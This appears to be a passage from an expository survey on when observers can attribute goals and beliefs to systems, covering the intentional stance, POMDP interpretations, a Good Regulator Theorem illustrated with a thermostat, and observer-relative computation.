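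However, a device that turns towards the smell of cheese with probability 0.8 would have the same probability of making each choice in these trials as an agent that wants cheese. The data can't favour either description, so which is more probable depends on their prior probabilities. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity need not settle which prior should be higher.

A new situation can provide better evidence. Suppose someone puts a wall between the mouse and the cheese, with a gap at one end. A device that only turns towards the smell will keep walking into the wall, whereas an agent that wants the cheese and knows about the gap will go round. If the mouse goes round, someone can still write a more complicated device rule that fits, but the agent description predicted this without any change. The observer chooses which models to compare, but the mouse's behaviour determines which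 one predicts its next move correctly. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful in practice if people state their assumptions.

### Goals and beliefs that an observer attributes

Some researchers study when an observer can consistently describe a system as having goals and beliefs, without deciding whether it really has them. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves that every system can be described this way. A description consists of an imagined environment and an event that counts as success, and it fits if the system's behaviour makes success as likely as possible in that environment. A trivial description, in which success is impossible, fits every system because all behaviour is then equally good.

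A stricter condition is that the system's behaviour must be the only optimal behaviour in the imagined environment. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system meets this condition if and only if it is deterministic. Except in some cases where memory is limited, a system that mixes two options at random can't meet it, because if the mixture is optimal, always taking one of the options is also optimal. Every clock still meets the stricter condition, so meeting it doesn't show that a system is an optimizer in any interesting sense.

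Internal states can restrict the choice of description further. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with the system holding beliefs, updating them, and acting optimally given them. In a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), the chooser can't see the full state of its surroundings.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a result of this kind for systems that keep something within limits. Conant and Ashby had claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it, but their proof covered only regulators that were not unnecessarily complex. In the new theorem, an agent with state x and an environment with state y change together by a fixed rule. The observer chooses a good set G of pairs (x, y). The agent is a good regulator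 if there is a set W of pairs such that:

- W is not empty
- every pair in W is also in G
- if the present pair is in W, so is the next one

An observer can then attribute to an agent in state x the belief that the environment is in one of the states y for which (x, y) is in W. When the agent receives a sensor reading and changes state, the pair can't leave W, so the new belief includes every environment state that was possible given the old belief and the reading.

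Suppose a heater warms a room by one degree at each step when on and lets it cool by one degree when off. After each step, the thermostat turns the heater on if the room is at 19 degrees or below and off if it is at 21 or above. At 20 it changes nothing. The system then cycles through (on, 19), (on, 20), (off, 21) and (off, 20). The beliefs we can attribute to the thermostat depend on which temperatures we count as good. With the largest possible W in each case, they are:

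| Good temperatures | Belief when on | Belief when off |
|---|---|---|
| 19 to 21 | 19 or 20 | 20 or 21 |
| 18 to 22 | 18 to 21 | 19 to 22 |
| 20 to 21 | none possible | none possible |

In the first two rows, an observer attributes different beliefs to the same thermostat. But the observer can't choose just any good set. No W exists for the third row, because the room soon leaves the range from 20 to 21 wherever it starts. Virgo and colleagues say that the goals and beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent, but that the patterns making them possible are real.

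The theorem allows trivial beliefs, so it also covers simple robots that seem to work without any model. A bottle cap that never changes state has a single fixed belief, that the water is somewhere inside. The definition of a good regulator is weaker than Flint's definition because W can contain a single pair. A pencil balanced exactly on its tip would count as a good regulator, although the slightest push would knock it over.

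The same difficulty arises in deciding what a system computes. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (Wolpert and Korbel, 2025) shows that many physical systems can be interpreted as performing infinitely many computations, depending on how an observer translates their states into inputs and outputs. Engineers choose this translation for a laptop before they build it, but nobody chose one for a brain or an ant colony. Like the engineers' translation, a goal chosen in advance has the advantage that it can turn out to be wrong, as 20 degrees does for the thermostat in the draughty room.
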